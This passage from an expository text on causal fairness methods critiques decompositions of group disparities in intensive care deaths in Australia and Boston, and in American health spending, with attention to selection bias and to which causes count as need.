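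Because the data could not have failed the test, passing it is not evidence for or against Berkeley. The theorem about models without discrimination does matter, because it means that a cleverer analysis of the same three columns would not help settle whether Berkeley discriminated unless it added assumptions about the hidden cause. Without such assumptions, someone would have to record the applicants' qualifications or run the experiment Kruskal had in mind, in which researchers send out fake applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

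### Hospitals in place of departments

In the medical version of this case, patients from groups A and B go to various hospitals, and each hospital decides whom to treat. Severity affects both which hospital patients go to and whether they are treated. Comparing treatment rates within each hospital corresponds to comparing admission rates within each department. The invented department's figures also apply here if severe cases replace strong applicants, group A replaces the men and group B replaces the women. The hospital then treats half the patients from each group, but it treats B's severe cases 20 percentage points less often than A's.

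In medicine, poor access to care can play the same role as the reputation that kept weaker women away. If members of B reach a specialist hospital only when they are very ill, B's patients there will need treatment more than A's. Their greater need raises B's treatment rate, which can hide that clinicians treat them less often than they would treat equally ill members of A. Unequal access therefore keeps people out of the hospital and can also make biased treatment inside it look fair.

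The path through the mediator is harder to excuse when the mediator is referral than when it is choice of department. Berkeley's applicants chose their departments, even if society had shaped the choice. But a patient usually sees a specialist because another doctor decided to refer her, and that decision can itself be discriminatory. An auditor who adjusts for hospital or referral leaves that decision out of the comparison and examines only the final decision about treatment.

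Pearl's inequalities can be more informative in medicine, because a region may have only one large hospital. If 90% of each group went there, the inequalities would fail once the hospital's treatment rates for the two groups differed by more than about 11 percentage points. But the proof assumes that the same share of each group would qualify for treatment under a common rule. This is plausible for men and women with equal talent, but much less so for groups with different histories of illness and care. If group A's members were sicker, a hospital that applied one rule to everybody could treat them so much more often that its rates would violate the inequalities.

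## Intensive care deaths in Australia and Boston: direct, indirect and confounded parts of a gap

An intensive care unit's records describe a patient's illness in detail from admission onwards, but leave out most of what decided who fell ill and who saw a doctor in time. In Australia, Indigenous patients (Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people) who enter intensive care die in hospital about as often as other patients do. Secombe, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Equity for Indigenous Australians in intensive care*, warned that this similarity "hides a complex story". Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, split the difference in death rates into direct, indirect and confounded parts, and did the same for African-American and White patients in Boston. The outcome is death rather than treatment, but the method works for either. In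 both countries the direct part favoured minority patients, possibly because of poor access to ordinary medical care.

### A graph with four boxes

The split relies on the standard fairness model, the template by Plečko and Bareinboim described earlier. It sorts the recorded variables into four boxes: the group (G), confounders that the group does not influence (Z), mediators that it may influence (W) and the outcome (Y). Arrows run from G to W and Y, from Z to W and Y, and from W to Y. A dashed two-headed arrow joins G and Z. The analyst doesn't have to specify what causes what within a box. For example, if diabetes and kidney disease are both mediators, the split is the same whichever one leads to the other.

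The dashed arrow between G and Z is the only hidden common cause that the model allows. It stands for whatever history made one group younger or poorer than the other. No other pair of boxes may share a hidden cause, and an appendix to Plečko and Bareinboim's monograph works out what goes wrong if one does:

| Boxes that share a hidden cause | What the analyst can still compute |
|---|---|
| Mediators and outcome | The confounded effect, and the direct and indirect effects combined |
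| Confounders and outcome | None of the effects |
| Group and mediators | None of the effects |
| Confounders and mediators | None of the effects |
| Group and outcome | None of the effects |

Drawing the variables in a box separately sometimes recovers the missing effects in the first four cases, but never in the last.

The first row is an obvious worry in intensive care. An undiagnosed infection can raise both a patient's severity score and her risk of death, and then the data cannot separate the direct effect from the indirect one. The data also cannot show whether such a cause exists. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, point out that the model is compatible with every possible distribution of the four kinds of variable, so, unlike at Berkeley, there is no test that the data could even in principle fail.

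### How the three parts add up

Zhang and Bareinboim devised the split because older measures, including the natural direct effect from the Berkeley case, don't measure confounding. They imagine a company that hires everyone with higher education and nobody else, in a society where education makes people less religious. All the non-believers get jobs and none of the believers do, a gap of 100 percentage points, even though religion has no effect on hiring, directly or through any mediator. Conversely, in one of their simulations the direct and indirect effects are about 80 points each but cancel, so the gap is under 1 point.

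For the intensive care data, let G be 1 for a majority patient and 0 for a minority patient, and let Y be 1 for a patient who dies in hospital. The raw gap is the majority's death rate minus the minority's, so a positive number means that majority patients die more often. The split goes through four death rates:

a = P(Y = 1 | G = 0)

b = Σ_z,w P(Y = 1 | G = 1, Z = z, W = w) × P(Z = z, W = w | G = 0)

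c = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | G = 1, Z = z) × P(Z = z | G = 0)

d = P(Y = 1 | G = 1)

The first and last are the actual death rates of minority and majority patients. To get b, the analyst takes each minority patient, looks up the death rate among majority patients with the same confounders and mediators, and averages the results. To get c, she does the same but matches on the confounders alone.

If the standard fairness model is correct, b and c also answer questions about what would have happened to the minority patients. The rate b is the share who would have died if their group had been different along the direct arrow only, with their mediators left as they were. The rate c is the share who would have died if their group had been different along the direct arrow and had also changed their mediators. The confounders stay the same throughout, because group does not influence them. The three parts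 are

direct effect = b − a

indirect effect = c − b

confounded effect = d − c

and their sum is (b − a) + (c − b) + (d − c) = d − a, the raw gap. The first two parts change something about the minority patients. The third compares minority patients, as they would have fared as members of the majority, with actual majority patients, so all that differs is the confounders. Zhang and Bareinboim write the indirect and confounded terms in the reverse direction, from majority to minority, and subtract them, which comes to the same thing. The sum holds whatever the equations behind the data are.

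As in the example of the two groups in pain, the effects are not additive, so the sizes of the parts depend on which group the analyst starts from. Plečko and colleagues found an interaction between the direct and indirect effects in both countries (p = 0.02 in each). Their published figures therefore apply to minority patients, and the figures for majority patients would be somewhat different.

### The patients and the result

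The Australian data come from a national registry that receives reports from 98% of the country's intensive care units. The American data come from a single hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

| | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2018–2024 | 2008–2019 |
| Patients | 1,035,890 | 38,844 |
| Minority patients | 38,736 Indigenous | 4,640 African-American |
| Confounders | Age, sex, socioeconomic status of the postcode | Age, sex |
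| Mediators | Predicted risk of death, diagnosis, whether the admission was planned | Organ failure score, index of chronic illness, diagnosis, whether the admission was planned |

With this many variables, hardly any two patients match exactly, so b and c have to come from statistical models. Plečko and colleagues fit models to the data and put the models' predictions into the formulas. They then correct the result with an influence function, which measures how much the estimate would change if one patient's record counted for slightly more. In this correction, called one-step debiasing, they add the average of the function over all patients, which removes most of the error introduced by the fitted models. The corrected estimate is approximately normally distributed across samples, so they can calculate a confidence interval for each part.

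They also found that the results changed little when they removed the patients with the fewest counterparts in the other group, up to 5% of the total, or when they filled in Indigenous status for the 58,788 patients for whom the registry lacked it. Filling it in assumes that, once the other variables are known, whether a patient's status is missing doesn't depend on what that status is.

| | Australia | Boston |
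|---|---|---|
| Death rate of minority patients (a) | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| Direct effect (b − a) | +0.5 points | +1.0 points |
| Indirect effect (c − b) | −2.7 points | −1.3 points |
| Confounded effect (d − c) | +1.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Death rate of majority patients (d) | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| Raw gap (d − a) | −0.4 points | +0.8 points |

Indigenous patients in Australia died slightly more often than others, while African-American patients in Boston died less often than White patients. But the direct, indirect and confounded parts of the gap each have the same sign in both places, and the totals differ because the harmful indirect effect is twice as large in Australia. In the Australian column, b is the death rate of non-Indigenous patients with the same recorded condition as the Indigenous patients, 8.4%, and c is the death rate of non-Indigenous patients who had only the same age, sex and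 kind of postcode, 5.7%.

The confounded effect comes mostly from age, because younger patients survive more often. Indigenous patients were on average 13.6 years younger than other patients, and African-American patients were 6.3 years younger than White patients. Indigenous patients also came from poorer postcodes, which has the opposite effect, but a smaller one.

It would be odd to call this an advantage if, as Plečko and colleagues think, minority patients enter intensive care younger because of chronic illness and poor access to primary care, meaning family doctors and local clinics. Group doesn't affect when people are born, but it can affect the age at which they become critically ill, and so the ages of the patients in the data. According to the monograph by Plečko and Bareinboim, if selection into the data depends only on group and the confounders, all three parts keep their values,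 but the confounded part becomes an effect of selection. On that reading, some of the 1.8 points reflect how early in life Indigenous Australians enter intensive care.

The indirect effect runs through health and the type of admission. In Australia, 69% of Indigenous admissions were for medical conditions rather than surgery, compared with 45% for other patients. In Boston, the figures were 75% for minority patients and 60% for others. At the same age, minority patients were also more likely to have an unplanned admission and had worse chronic health. Indigenous patients were more severely ill at admission, but organ failure scores in Boston did not clearly differ between groups after adjusting for age.

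### Why minority patients appeared to do better

The direct effect surprisingly favoured minority patients. Among patients whose records look the same, those from the minority were more likely to survive, by half a percentage point in Australia and one point in Boston. When Plečko and colleagues broke this down by age and type of admission, they found the pattern in medical admissions in both countries but not in surgical ones.

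They consider biology an unlikely explanation, since it should affect surgical patients too, and since Indigenous Australians and African Americans have very different ancestry. They prefer the tipping over hypothesis. Doctors catch many complications early in people with good primary care, so only the worst cases reach intensive care. When people lack that care, preventable complications tip over into emergencies. The minority's intensive care patients then include more of the milder cases, and a smaller share of them die.

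If this is right, Indigenous people should enter intensive care more often for medical reasons. Plečko and colleagues compared the registry with census figures and found that, at the same age, Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical condition and 79% more likely after emergency surgery, but 14% less likely after planned surgery. They could not do the same for Boston because the records came from one hospital, with no defined population to compare them with.

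They then divided the patients into twelve cells, by four age bands and three types of admission, and checked whether the cells with the most excess admissions were also those where Indigenous patients had the largest survival advantage. The correlation was 0.45. They also followed the patients who left hospital alive. In both countries, minority patients were more likely to return to intensive care than majority patients with similar records. The cells with more excess readmissions also had larger survival advantages, with correlations of 0.74 in Australia and 0.81 in Boston. In Australia, excess readmissions and excess admissions correlated at 0.88.

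This evidence is weaker than it looks. The confidence interval for the first correlation, 0.22 to 0.68, comes from resampling patients, so it reflects the noise within each cell but not the possibility that the twelve cells correlate by chance. With twelve data points, a correlation usually has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and the first is only 0.45. The correlations with readmission exceed this threshold, but people who are often ill are admitted to intensive care and readmitted more often, whoever their family doctor is. Readmission is also defined only for survivors, which adds another layer of selection.

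The admission figures cannot separate poor access from more disease. Plečko and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for how common each illness is in the two populations. The difference is large for some illnesses. In a slightly earlier extract from the same registry, 8.2% of Indigenous patients had kidney failure requiring dialysis, against 2.9% of others. More disease by itself would increase admissions without making the average case milder.

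Indigenous patients were more severely ill according to the recorded scores, so the hypothesis that they were less severely ill requires them to have been healthier than those scores suggested. Plečko and colleagues accept this and infer from the better survival that the patients' "actual condition was less severe than the data showed". That may well be true, but the hypothesis was supposed to explain the better survival, so the survival cannot also serve as evidence for it.

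### A map of admission rates

Plečko and colleagues used the admission ratio to build a monitoring tool, the Indigenous Intensive Care Equity Radar. It maps how much more likely Indigenous people are to enter intensive care than other people of the same age in each statistical area of Australia. An excess below 10% is classed as no risk and one above 200% as extreme, with moderate, substantial and severe in between. In part of Perth, Indigenous people were more than four times as likely to enter intensive care as others, and in one outback area up to ten times as likely.

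The map is a sensible place to start asking questions, because an excess that large needs explaining whatever its cause. But it is a seriously flawed measure of access to primary care, because admissions also depend on access to intensive care itself. If an outback region lost its retrieval flights and critically ill Indigenous people died at home, its ratio would fall and the region would look better on the map. To avoid mistaking this for better access to primary care, a health department would have to compare the map with deaths outside hospital, or with direct measures such as visits to a doctor.

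### What selection does to the direct effect

An invented example suggests that, if the tipping over hypothesis is true, the direct effect is not an effect of group on survival. Each group has 200 people with the same disease, 100 with a grave form and 100 with a mild one. All the grave cases go to intensive care. Primary care keeps 80 of the mild cases out of hospital in the majority but only 20 in the minority, and the rest go to intensive care too. The severity score does not distinguish grave cases from mild ones, so every patient's record looks the same. The unit treats everyone alike, and 20% of the grave cases and 5% of the mild ones die there.

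| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Grave cases in intensive care | 100 | 100 |
| Mild cases in intensive care | 20 | 80 |
| Deaths | 20 + 1 = 21 | 20 + 4 = 24 |
| Death rate in intensive care | 17.5% | 13.3% |

No patient in the unit would have had a different chance of survival as a member of the other group, and three more people died in the minority than in the majority. Yet the formula gives a direct effect of 4.2 points in the minority's favour, entirely because of the 60 extra mild cases, who should not have been in the unit. The unit could even treat minority patients worse and still appear to favour them. If 22 of their grave cases and 5 of their mild ones had died, their death rate would have been 15%, still below the majority's.

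In the graph, admission is a collider, like the choice of department at Berkeley. Group affects admission through primary care, and hidden severity affects both admission and death. Restricting the data to admitted patients therefore links group to hidden severity, with the same consequence as a hidden common cause of group and outcome. The analyst cannot recover any of the effects in this case, which is the bottom row of the table of forbidden causes. The monograph's reassurance about selection does not apply here, because it holds only when selection depends on nothing except group and confounders.

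Very little hidden selection would be enough to produce these direct effects. If 20% of grave cases and 5% of other cases died, a difference of just over 3 percentage points in the share of grave cases would produce the entire Australian effect, and a difference of 7 points would produce the entire Boston effect. No severity score is precise enough to rule out differences this small. The study reports sensitivity analyses for missing records and for patients without counterparts, but none for hidden severity.

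Selection probably distorts the indirect effect as well. Patients who go to intensive care after a planned operation rarely die, and Indigenous Australians get fewer planned operations. The majority's easier access to surgery therefore brings more low-risk patients into intensive care, which lowers the majority's death rate there without making anyone healthier. Part of the −2.7 points will be due to this. Taken literally, the rate c also gives an Indigenous patient with blood poisoning the majority's mix of diagnoses and admission types, which includes many planned operations. It is hard to see how this could have happened to her, even leaving aside what it means to change only a person's ancestry.

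Plečko and colleagues acknowledge that the excess of admissions "constitutes a selection bias" that may explain the direct effect, and they warn against reading the sign of an effect as proof for or against discrimination. In their conclusion, they write that the milder cases spuriously reduce the minority's risk of death. But they also list the direct effect among three causal effects that explain the disparity, where it does not belong if their hypothesis is right.

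They argue that the missing socioeconomic data would strengthen their finding. Minority patients are poorer and poverty raises the risk of death, so comparing equally poor patients should favour the minority even more. This holds if poverty matters only once people are ill enough for intensive care. But poverty also keeps people away from family doctors. Poor White patients in Boston may have ended up in intensive care with mild conditions, just as poor African-American patients did, and adjusting for poverty would then shrink the direct effect.

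Methods exist for correcting this kind of selection, but they need data from outside the hospital. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (Khan, Sequeira and colleagues, 2025) studies how socioeconomic position affects whether a clinic puts patients on the waiting list for a liver transplant. Only patients who complete a long evaluation get a decision, and those without money, transport or stable housing are more likely to drop out. The paper's corrected formula estimates risks among patients who finished the evaluation, then weights those risks by the characteristics of everyone who was referred. It works only if the characteristics available for everyone account for any link between dropping out and the decision. In Australia, the census gives the age and Indigenous status of people who never entered intensive care, but not how ill they were. Linking the registry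 to primary care records could supply that information, and would also test the tipping over hypothesis directly.

### An earlier analysis with the opposite sign

Estimates from the same registry differ on whether Indigenous patients do better than similar non-Indigenous patients. In *Twelve‐month mortality outcomes for Indigenous and non‐Indigenous people*, Secombe, Brown and colleagues (2022) analysed 330,712 admissions from 2017 to 2019. After adjusting for age, diagnosis, severity of illness and socioeconomic status, they found that Indigenous patients had 11% higher odds of dying in hospital. The causal study's direct effect corresponds to odds that are roughly 6% lower. Paul Secombe and David Pilcher worked on both studies.

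Several differences between the two analyses could explain this. Secombe and colleagues left out 35% of admissions, many of them because the records could not be linked to the national death index. They also removed the points for age from the severity score, adjusted for age separately, and used a conventional regression instead of flexible models. The causal study doesn't mention the discrepancy, and neither paper settles which choice matters. The earlier result is not especially firm either, since its confidence interval for in-hospital deaths runs from 1% to 22% higher odds. But an effect of half a point is a weak basis for a theory about primary care when its sign depends on how the analysts adjusted for severity.

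The results after discharge are clearer. Twelve months after admission, the adjusted odds of death were 24% higher for Indigenous patients. Secombe and colleagues suggest that faster disease progression and restricted access to care before and after intensive care may be reasons. The choice of outcome therefore also affects what an audit finds. An audit that counts only deaths in hospital would record a patient as a survivor even if they went home to a town without a doctor and died there months later.

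Their check on the recording of Indigenous status has its own selection problem. When they counted people as Indigenous if either the registry or the death index recorded them as Indigenous, the excess odds at twelve months rose from 24% to 55%. But the death index contains only people who have died, so the broader definition could add only dead patients to the Indigenous group, and the increase is at least partly an artefact.

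### Later uses of the framework

The intensive care study has quickly become a standard illustration. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025), a review from the same year, cites it as showing consistent mechanisms in the two countries. However, effects with matching signs do not establish that the mechanisms are consistent. The two datasets measure severity differently and only one records socioeconomic status, so "direct" means something different in each. The same form of selection could also produce the same signs in both.

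*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to continuous protected attributes such as age by measuring how fast the outcome changes along each path. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the three-part split to text that language models produce. When hidden causes make the effects impossible to compute, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) looks for bounds on them. Bounds would suit the intensive care data better than a single figure.

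All of these still depend on someone correctly classifying each variable, for example as a mediator or a confounder. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, tried two graphs on the records of 299 heart failure patients, one drawn with a medical expert and one that an algorithm inferred from the data. The direct effect of sex on death went from −6.9 points under the expert's graph to +3.2 under the algorithm's, and the indirect effect went from −4.5 to +5.0. With so few patients the estimates are extremely noisy, and neither effect is distinguishable from zero under the expert's graph. The estimates changed because the algorithm's graph turned every mediator except one, a measure of how well the heart pumps, into a confounder.

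The same problem affects FairMind, a tool that computes the split automatically and has a language model write up the results (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026, *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*). It assumes that the boxes share no hidden causes beyond the one the standard fairness model allows. In one demonstration on American census data, women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income. With education as the confounder and working hours as the mediator, the direct effect of sex accounts for about 16 of those points. A second demonstration on the same data uses family relationship and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators. The confounded part then makes up 97% of the gap, and Berarducci and colleagues conclude that there is no substantial discrimination.

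The categories of the relationship variable include "husband" and "wife", so adjusting for it comes close to adjusting for sex itself, and there are almost no female husbands to compare with the male ones. The formulas still give an estimate, though anyone who read the list of categories would probably notice the problem.

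## Racial gaps in health spending: which causes count as need

It is hard to imagine changing only a patient's ancestry, as the analysis of intensive care deaths required. Researchers can instead ask which racial differences in care are justified. In the United States, they usually start from *Unequal Treatment* (2003), a report that Congress requested from the Institute of Medicine. It defines a disparity as the difference in care between racial groups that remains after removing the parts due to clinical need, the appropriateness of treatment and patients' preferences. Preferences count only if patients fully understand their options.

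The report's definition also excludes differences due to "access-related factors" such as insurance, because Congress had asked about differences that access to care could not explain. Researchers often describe the definition more broadly, counting differences due to income, insurance and access as part of the disparity. Under this version, a group that gets less care because fewer of its members have insurance suffers a disparity. The broader version comes from researchers who turned the definition into a statistical method. McGuire, Alegria and Cook (2006) found larger disparities in mental health care than competing methods did, because they included the effects of mediators such as income. Lê Cook, McGuire and Lock (2010), in *Comparing Methods of Racial and Ethnic Disparities Measurement across Different Settings*, found that methods based on the broader version agreed with one another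 and all gave larger disparities than a regression that reports the effect of race left after adjustment.

The choice of which causes count as need can matter a great deal. In an invented example, everyone in groups A and B has the same diagnosis, so their recorded need is equal.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with insurance | 90% | 60% |
| Yearly spending per insured person | $6,000 | $5,500 |
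| Yearly spending per uninsured person | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Yearly spending per person, whole group | $5,600 | $3,900 |

The racial gap in health spending is $1,700 per person, or $500 among people with the same insurance status. Both are correct figures for the disparity, the first under the broad version of the definition and the second under the report's own wording.

### Giving one group the other's insurance

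If B had A's insurance coverage and nothing else about B changed, B's spending would be 90% of $5,500 plus 10% of $1,500, or $5,100. The gap would fall by $1,200, and $500 would remain. This calculation follows the proposal by Jackson and VanderWeele mentioned earlier, from *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017). Researchers call the method causal decomposition, the $1,200 the disparity reduction, and the $500 the residual disparity. The method doesn't require anyone to specify what would happen if a member of B became a member of A.

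In general, let G be 0 for group A and 1 for group B, let M be the mediator and let Y be the outcome. The other recorded variables fall into two sets, V and N. The imagined intervention gives each member of B a value of M drawn at random from the members of A who have the same V. B's average outcome would then be

m* = Σ_m,n,v E(Y | G = 1, M = m, N = n, V = v) × P(M = m | G = 0, V = v) × P(N = n, V = v | G = 1)

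The first factor is B's average outcome for people with given characteristics, the second is A's distribution of the mediator, and the third is B's distribution of everything else. In the spending example, the disparity reduction is m* − E(Y | G = 1) and the residual is E(Y | G = 0) − m*.

The formula is correct under these assumptions:

- within group B, the mediator and the outcome have no hidden common cause once V and N are known;
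- any value of the mediator that members of A have also occurs among comparable members of B;
- the two groups overlap in V;
- a person's outcome would be the same whether the value of the mediator came about naturally or through the intervention.

This list of forbidden causes is much shorter than the one in the standard fairness model. In that model, a hidden common cause of group and outcome makes every effect impossible to compute, but here it is a problem only if it also creates a hidden link between the mediator and the outcome within group B.

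The last assumption is harder to meet than it looks because insurance plans differ. If B's insured members have employer plans and the newly insured would get a cheaper public plan, $5,500 is the wrong forecast of the newly insured members' spending.

Jackson and VanderWeele applied their method to the wages of Black and White American men in their early forties, whom a survey had followed since 1979. In an earlier analysis, adjusting for scores on a military aptitude test had removed 72% of the gap in log wages, but that analysis did not account for the men's family circumstances in childhood.

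| What becomes equal | Gap in log wages | Black men's typical wage compared with White men's |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.41 | 34% lower |
| Childhood circumstances | −0.30 | 26% lower |
| Test scores | −0.14 | 13% lower |
| Both | −0.11 | 10% lower |

Equalizing test scores alone would narrow the gap almost as much as equalizing both scores and childhood circumstances, because most of the estimated effect of childhood circumstances operates through the scores. But the estimated remaining gap of −0.14 has a standard error of 0.10, so the true remaining gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to −0.34, which is most of the original gap.

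This approach suits a government choosing between policies better than a court assigning blame. In the insurance example, the residual $500 might come from prejudiced clinicians, but also from language barriers or long journeys. Discrimination could also contribute to the $1,200 if B's members lack insurance because employers with good health plans refuse to hire them.

### Who decides what is allowable

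Someone has to decide which variables V includes. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (Jackson, 2019) calls these variables allowable, meaning that it is fair for the intervention to depend on them. In its example, a health system wants to reduce a racial gap in blood pressure control by changing how often doctors strengthen patients' treatment. Under the intervention, Black patients would get stronger treatment as often as White patients of the same age and sex with the same blood pressure and diabetes status.

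Education and private insurance affect both treatment and blood pressure, so the analyst has to adjust for them to avoid confounding. But they are not allowable, so they go in N. If the intervention also matched patients on insurance, poorly insured Black patients would get the same treatment as poorly insured White patients, and the inequality due to unequal insurance would remain. Ordinary adjustment puts every variable in V, so adjusting for insurance to avoid confounding also means treating differences due to insurance as fair.

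The same problem appears in the wage data. Equalising test scores only among men with similar childhoods would cut the wage gap within those groups from −0.30 to −0.11, but would leave the score differences that come from Black men's poorer childhoods.

Illness is the most difficult case because a past lack of care may have made it worse, as with the two groups in pain. A doctor must consider a patient's chronic disease when choosing a treatment. But Jackson argues that whether to adjust for it when measuring a gap in later health depends on the purpose. Adjusting hides the effects of past neglect, but without adjustment, clinics with the sickest patients would rank unfairly low in a league table and have a reason to turn such patients away.

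### American health spending in 2009 and 2016

Ou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts*, used a national household survey that covered 20,789 adults in 2009 and 19,508 in 2016. They placed four mediators in a causal order:

- socioeconomic status, meaning income, education and employment;
- insurance;
- health behaviour, meaning smoking and physical activity;
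- health status, including weight, self-rated health and diagnosed diseases.

They compared the groups as if all had the same mix of age, sex, region, marital status and family poverty. For each mediator, they then estimated how a minority group's spending would change if its members had the same distribution of that mediator as White people with the same values of the earlier mediators. The table gives the 2016 results as ratios with 95% confidence intervals.

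| | White compared with Black | White compared with Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Whole gap | 2.08 (1.84–2.33) | 3.37 (3.01–3.74) |
| Socioeconomic status | 1.07 (1.02–1.12) | 1.28 (1.21–1.35) |
| Insurance | 1.00 (0.97–1.02) | 1.25 (1.20–1.29) |
| Health behaviour | 1.00 (0.98–1.02) | 1.02 (0.99–1.06) |
| Health status | 1.06 (1.00–1.12) | 1.38 (1.30–1.46) |
| Difference with all four mediators held fixed | 1.77 (1.61–1.93) | 1.83 (1.68–1.98) |

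Giving Hispanic adults the same insurance coverage as White adults would raise their spending by about 25%, but the same change would not affect spending by Black adults. Insurance also accounted for a spending ratio of 1.09 between White and Asian adults in 2009, which fell to 1.00 by 2016, after the Affordable Care Act had expanded coverage. Most of the gap between White and Black adults remains when all four mediators are the same, so its causes are largely unrecorded. The separate ratios do not multiply to the whole gap, because each is calculated by changing one mediator and leaving the others at the minority group's values.

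Ou and colleagues rank socioeconomic status first among the mediators, but in their main estimates it has the largest effect in only three of twelve comparisons (six pairs of groups in each of two years). They may also be underestimating its effect. They adjust for family poverty as a stand-in for childhood circumstances, but the survey records the poverty of an adult's current family. That is close to income, so the adjustment probably removes part of the effect they meant to measure before the decomposition begins.

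Because spending is very uneven, Ou and colleagues averaged its logarithm, so a ratio of 3.37 also does not mean that White adults spent 3.37 times as much. They entered zero for people who spent nothing, who made up 19% of adults in 2009. The logarithm of $1 is also zero, so this effectively counted non-spenders as having spent a dollar. The size of the gap therefore depends on the currency unit. If one group had 10 percentage points more people with any spending, measuring in cents instead of dollars would multiply the ratio by about 1.6.

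The row for health status is the most relevant to what counts as need. Dividing 3.37 by 1.38 removes health status from the gap between White and Hispanic adults and leaves a ratio of about 2.4, which Ou and colleagues relate to the Institute of Medicine's definition. But the 1.38 means that Hispanic adults would spend more if they had White adults' recorded health, so they appear in the records to need less care. Ou and colleagues suggest that this may be because White adults have better access to screening, so doctors find more of their diseases. Suppose 30% of each group has diabetes, but doctors have diagnosed 27% of one group and 18% of the other. The 9-point difference looks like a difference in need, and adjusting for it would remove some of the unequal access that the broad version of the definition is supposed to count as part of the disparity.

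### A hidden cause of insurance and spending

In the example of groups A and B, suppose that some members of B have a severe form of the illness that nobody recorded, and that they try harder to get insurance. Of every 1,000 members of B, 600 have insurance and 400 do not. The severe form affects 450 of the insured and 100 of the uninsured. A mild case without insurance costs $500 a year, severity adds $4,000 and insurance adds $2,000. Average spending is still $5,500 with insurance and $1,500 without, so the data look the same as before. But covering another 300 people now adds $2,000 for each of them instead of $4,000. The true disparity reduction is therefore $600 per member of B, half the estimate.

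Shen, Visoki and colleagues (2024), in *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions*, measure how strong such a hidden cause must be to overturn a result. They use an estimate that reweights group B. Each insured member gets a weight of 1.5 (90% divided by 60%) and each uninsured member gets 0.25 (10% divided by 40%), and the weighted average is again $5,100. With the hidden cause on record, people would get different weights. Let w be the weight the analyst used and w* the correct one. The method assumes that

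1/Λ ≤ w*/w ≤ Λ

for everybody. If Λ is 1, the weights are correct. For any larger value, a computer finds the lowest and highest averages that the permitted weights can produce, which are bounds on m*. Shen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, repeatedly resampling the data gives valid confidence intervals around these bounds. The important number is the smallest Λ at which the disparity reduction could be zero. If it is close to 1, a weak hidden cause could account for the whole finding.

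In the example, the reduction could vanish once Λ reaches about 1.8. If A's members have 90% coverage whether their illness is severe or mild, the correct weight for a severe case without insurance is 0.55, which is 2.2 times the weight the analyst used. Although 2.2 exceeds 1.8, this hidden cause only halves the reduction. Λ limits how wrong each weight can be, and the bounds are calculated as if all the errors push in the same direction. Shen and colleagues note that some values inside the bounds may be impossible for any real hidden cause to produce.

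A Λ of 1.8 is hard to judge from experience as large or small, so Shen and colleagues re-express it with two parameters that are easier to judge. In the example, severe illness is 50 percentage points more common among the insured and adds $4,000 to spending. Multiplying these figures gives the $2,000 by which the analyst overestimates the effect of insurance. Researchers can calibrate figures like these against causes they did record, for example by asking whether a hidden cause would have to matter more than income does.

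Shen and colleagues applied the method to suicidal thoughts among gay, lesbian and bisexual adolescents. A review of 20 studies had found a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in 28% of sexual minority youth and 12% of heterosexual youth. The mediator was whether adolescents said their parents could comfort them when they were upset. Age and sex were allowable variables. The weights also adjusted for non-allowable variables, including income, family conflict and bullying. Giving sexual minority youth the same parental support as their heterosexual peers would narrow the gap only slightly. The reduction was not statistically significant, and unmeasured confounding could easily explain it.

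The analysis compares adolescents who gave every parent the top rating on both questions with those who gave no parent a top rating on either. It excludes everyone in between, leaving 4,510 of 11,622 participants. The result therefore applies to extremes of support, and a smaller improvement in the middle of the range could have a different effect. Excluding people based on the mediator may also make the two groups less comparable, if the reasons adolescents fall in the middle differ between the groups.

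### Between hospitals and within them

Equalising two groups' treatment rates may not help if the quality of the treatment differs. Shen and colleagues mention a 2022 study of emergency surgery, in which equalising the odds of an operation did not explain the difference in complication rates between Black and White patients. A health service would then want to know whether the groups go to different hospitals or fare differently in the same ones.

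Suppose one hospital gives a treatment to 80% of patients from group A and 70% from group B, and another gives it to 50% and 40%. If 80% of A's patients but only 40% of B's go to the first hospital, the overall treatment rates are 74% and 52%. If B's patients went to the two hospitals in the same proportions as A's, their rate would rise to 64%. So 12 points of the 22-point gap come from which hospital patients go to, and 10 come from differences in treatment rates within each hospital.

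Such comparisons become too numerous to manage when there are many hospitals and several groups. *Causal Variance Decompositions for Measuring Health Inequalities* instead averages the squared differences between groups, which gives shares of the total variance in treatment. The paper studies brachytherapy (radiation from a source placed inside the body) for cervical cancer, comparing four racial and ethnic groups across 11 American cancer registries. In the main regression model, unequal access to registries accounts for 0.17% of the variance (95% confidence interval 0.09% to 0.30%), and differences between groups within registries account for 0.21% (0.07% to 0.49%). Average differences between registries account for 4.28%. The paper concludes that racial inequality in brachytherapy is minimal.

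Shares of variance make inequality look smaller than it is. When the outcome is whether a patient gets a treatment, nearly all the variance lies between individuals. In these data, a gap of 10 percentage points between two equally large groups would account for about 1% of the variance. The 0.21% corresponds to a typical difference of about 2 points from the average, but it could also come from one group that makes up a tenth of patients and gets brachytherapy 7 points less often than average.

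The analysis adjusts for income, marital status and living outside a city as well as the stage of the cancer, so it treats them all as allowable. Its figures for access therefore leave out inequality that arises through poverty or distance. The registries are also a poor substitute for hospitals, since most of them cover a whole state. If Black women in Georgia mostly went to hospitals without brachytherapy equipment, the analysis would count the resulting gap in treatment as a difference within the Georgia registry, even though unequal access to hospitals caused it.

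## Law school grades: inferring a hidden ability from the data

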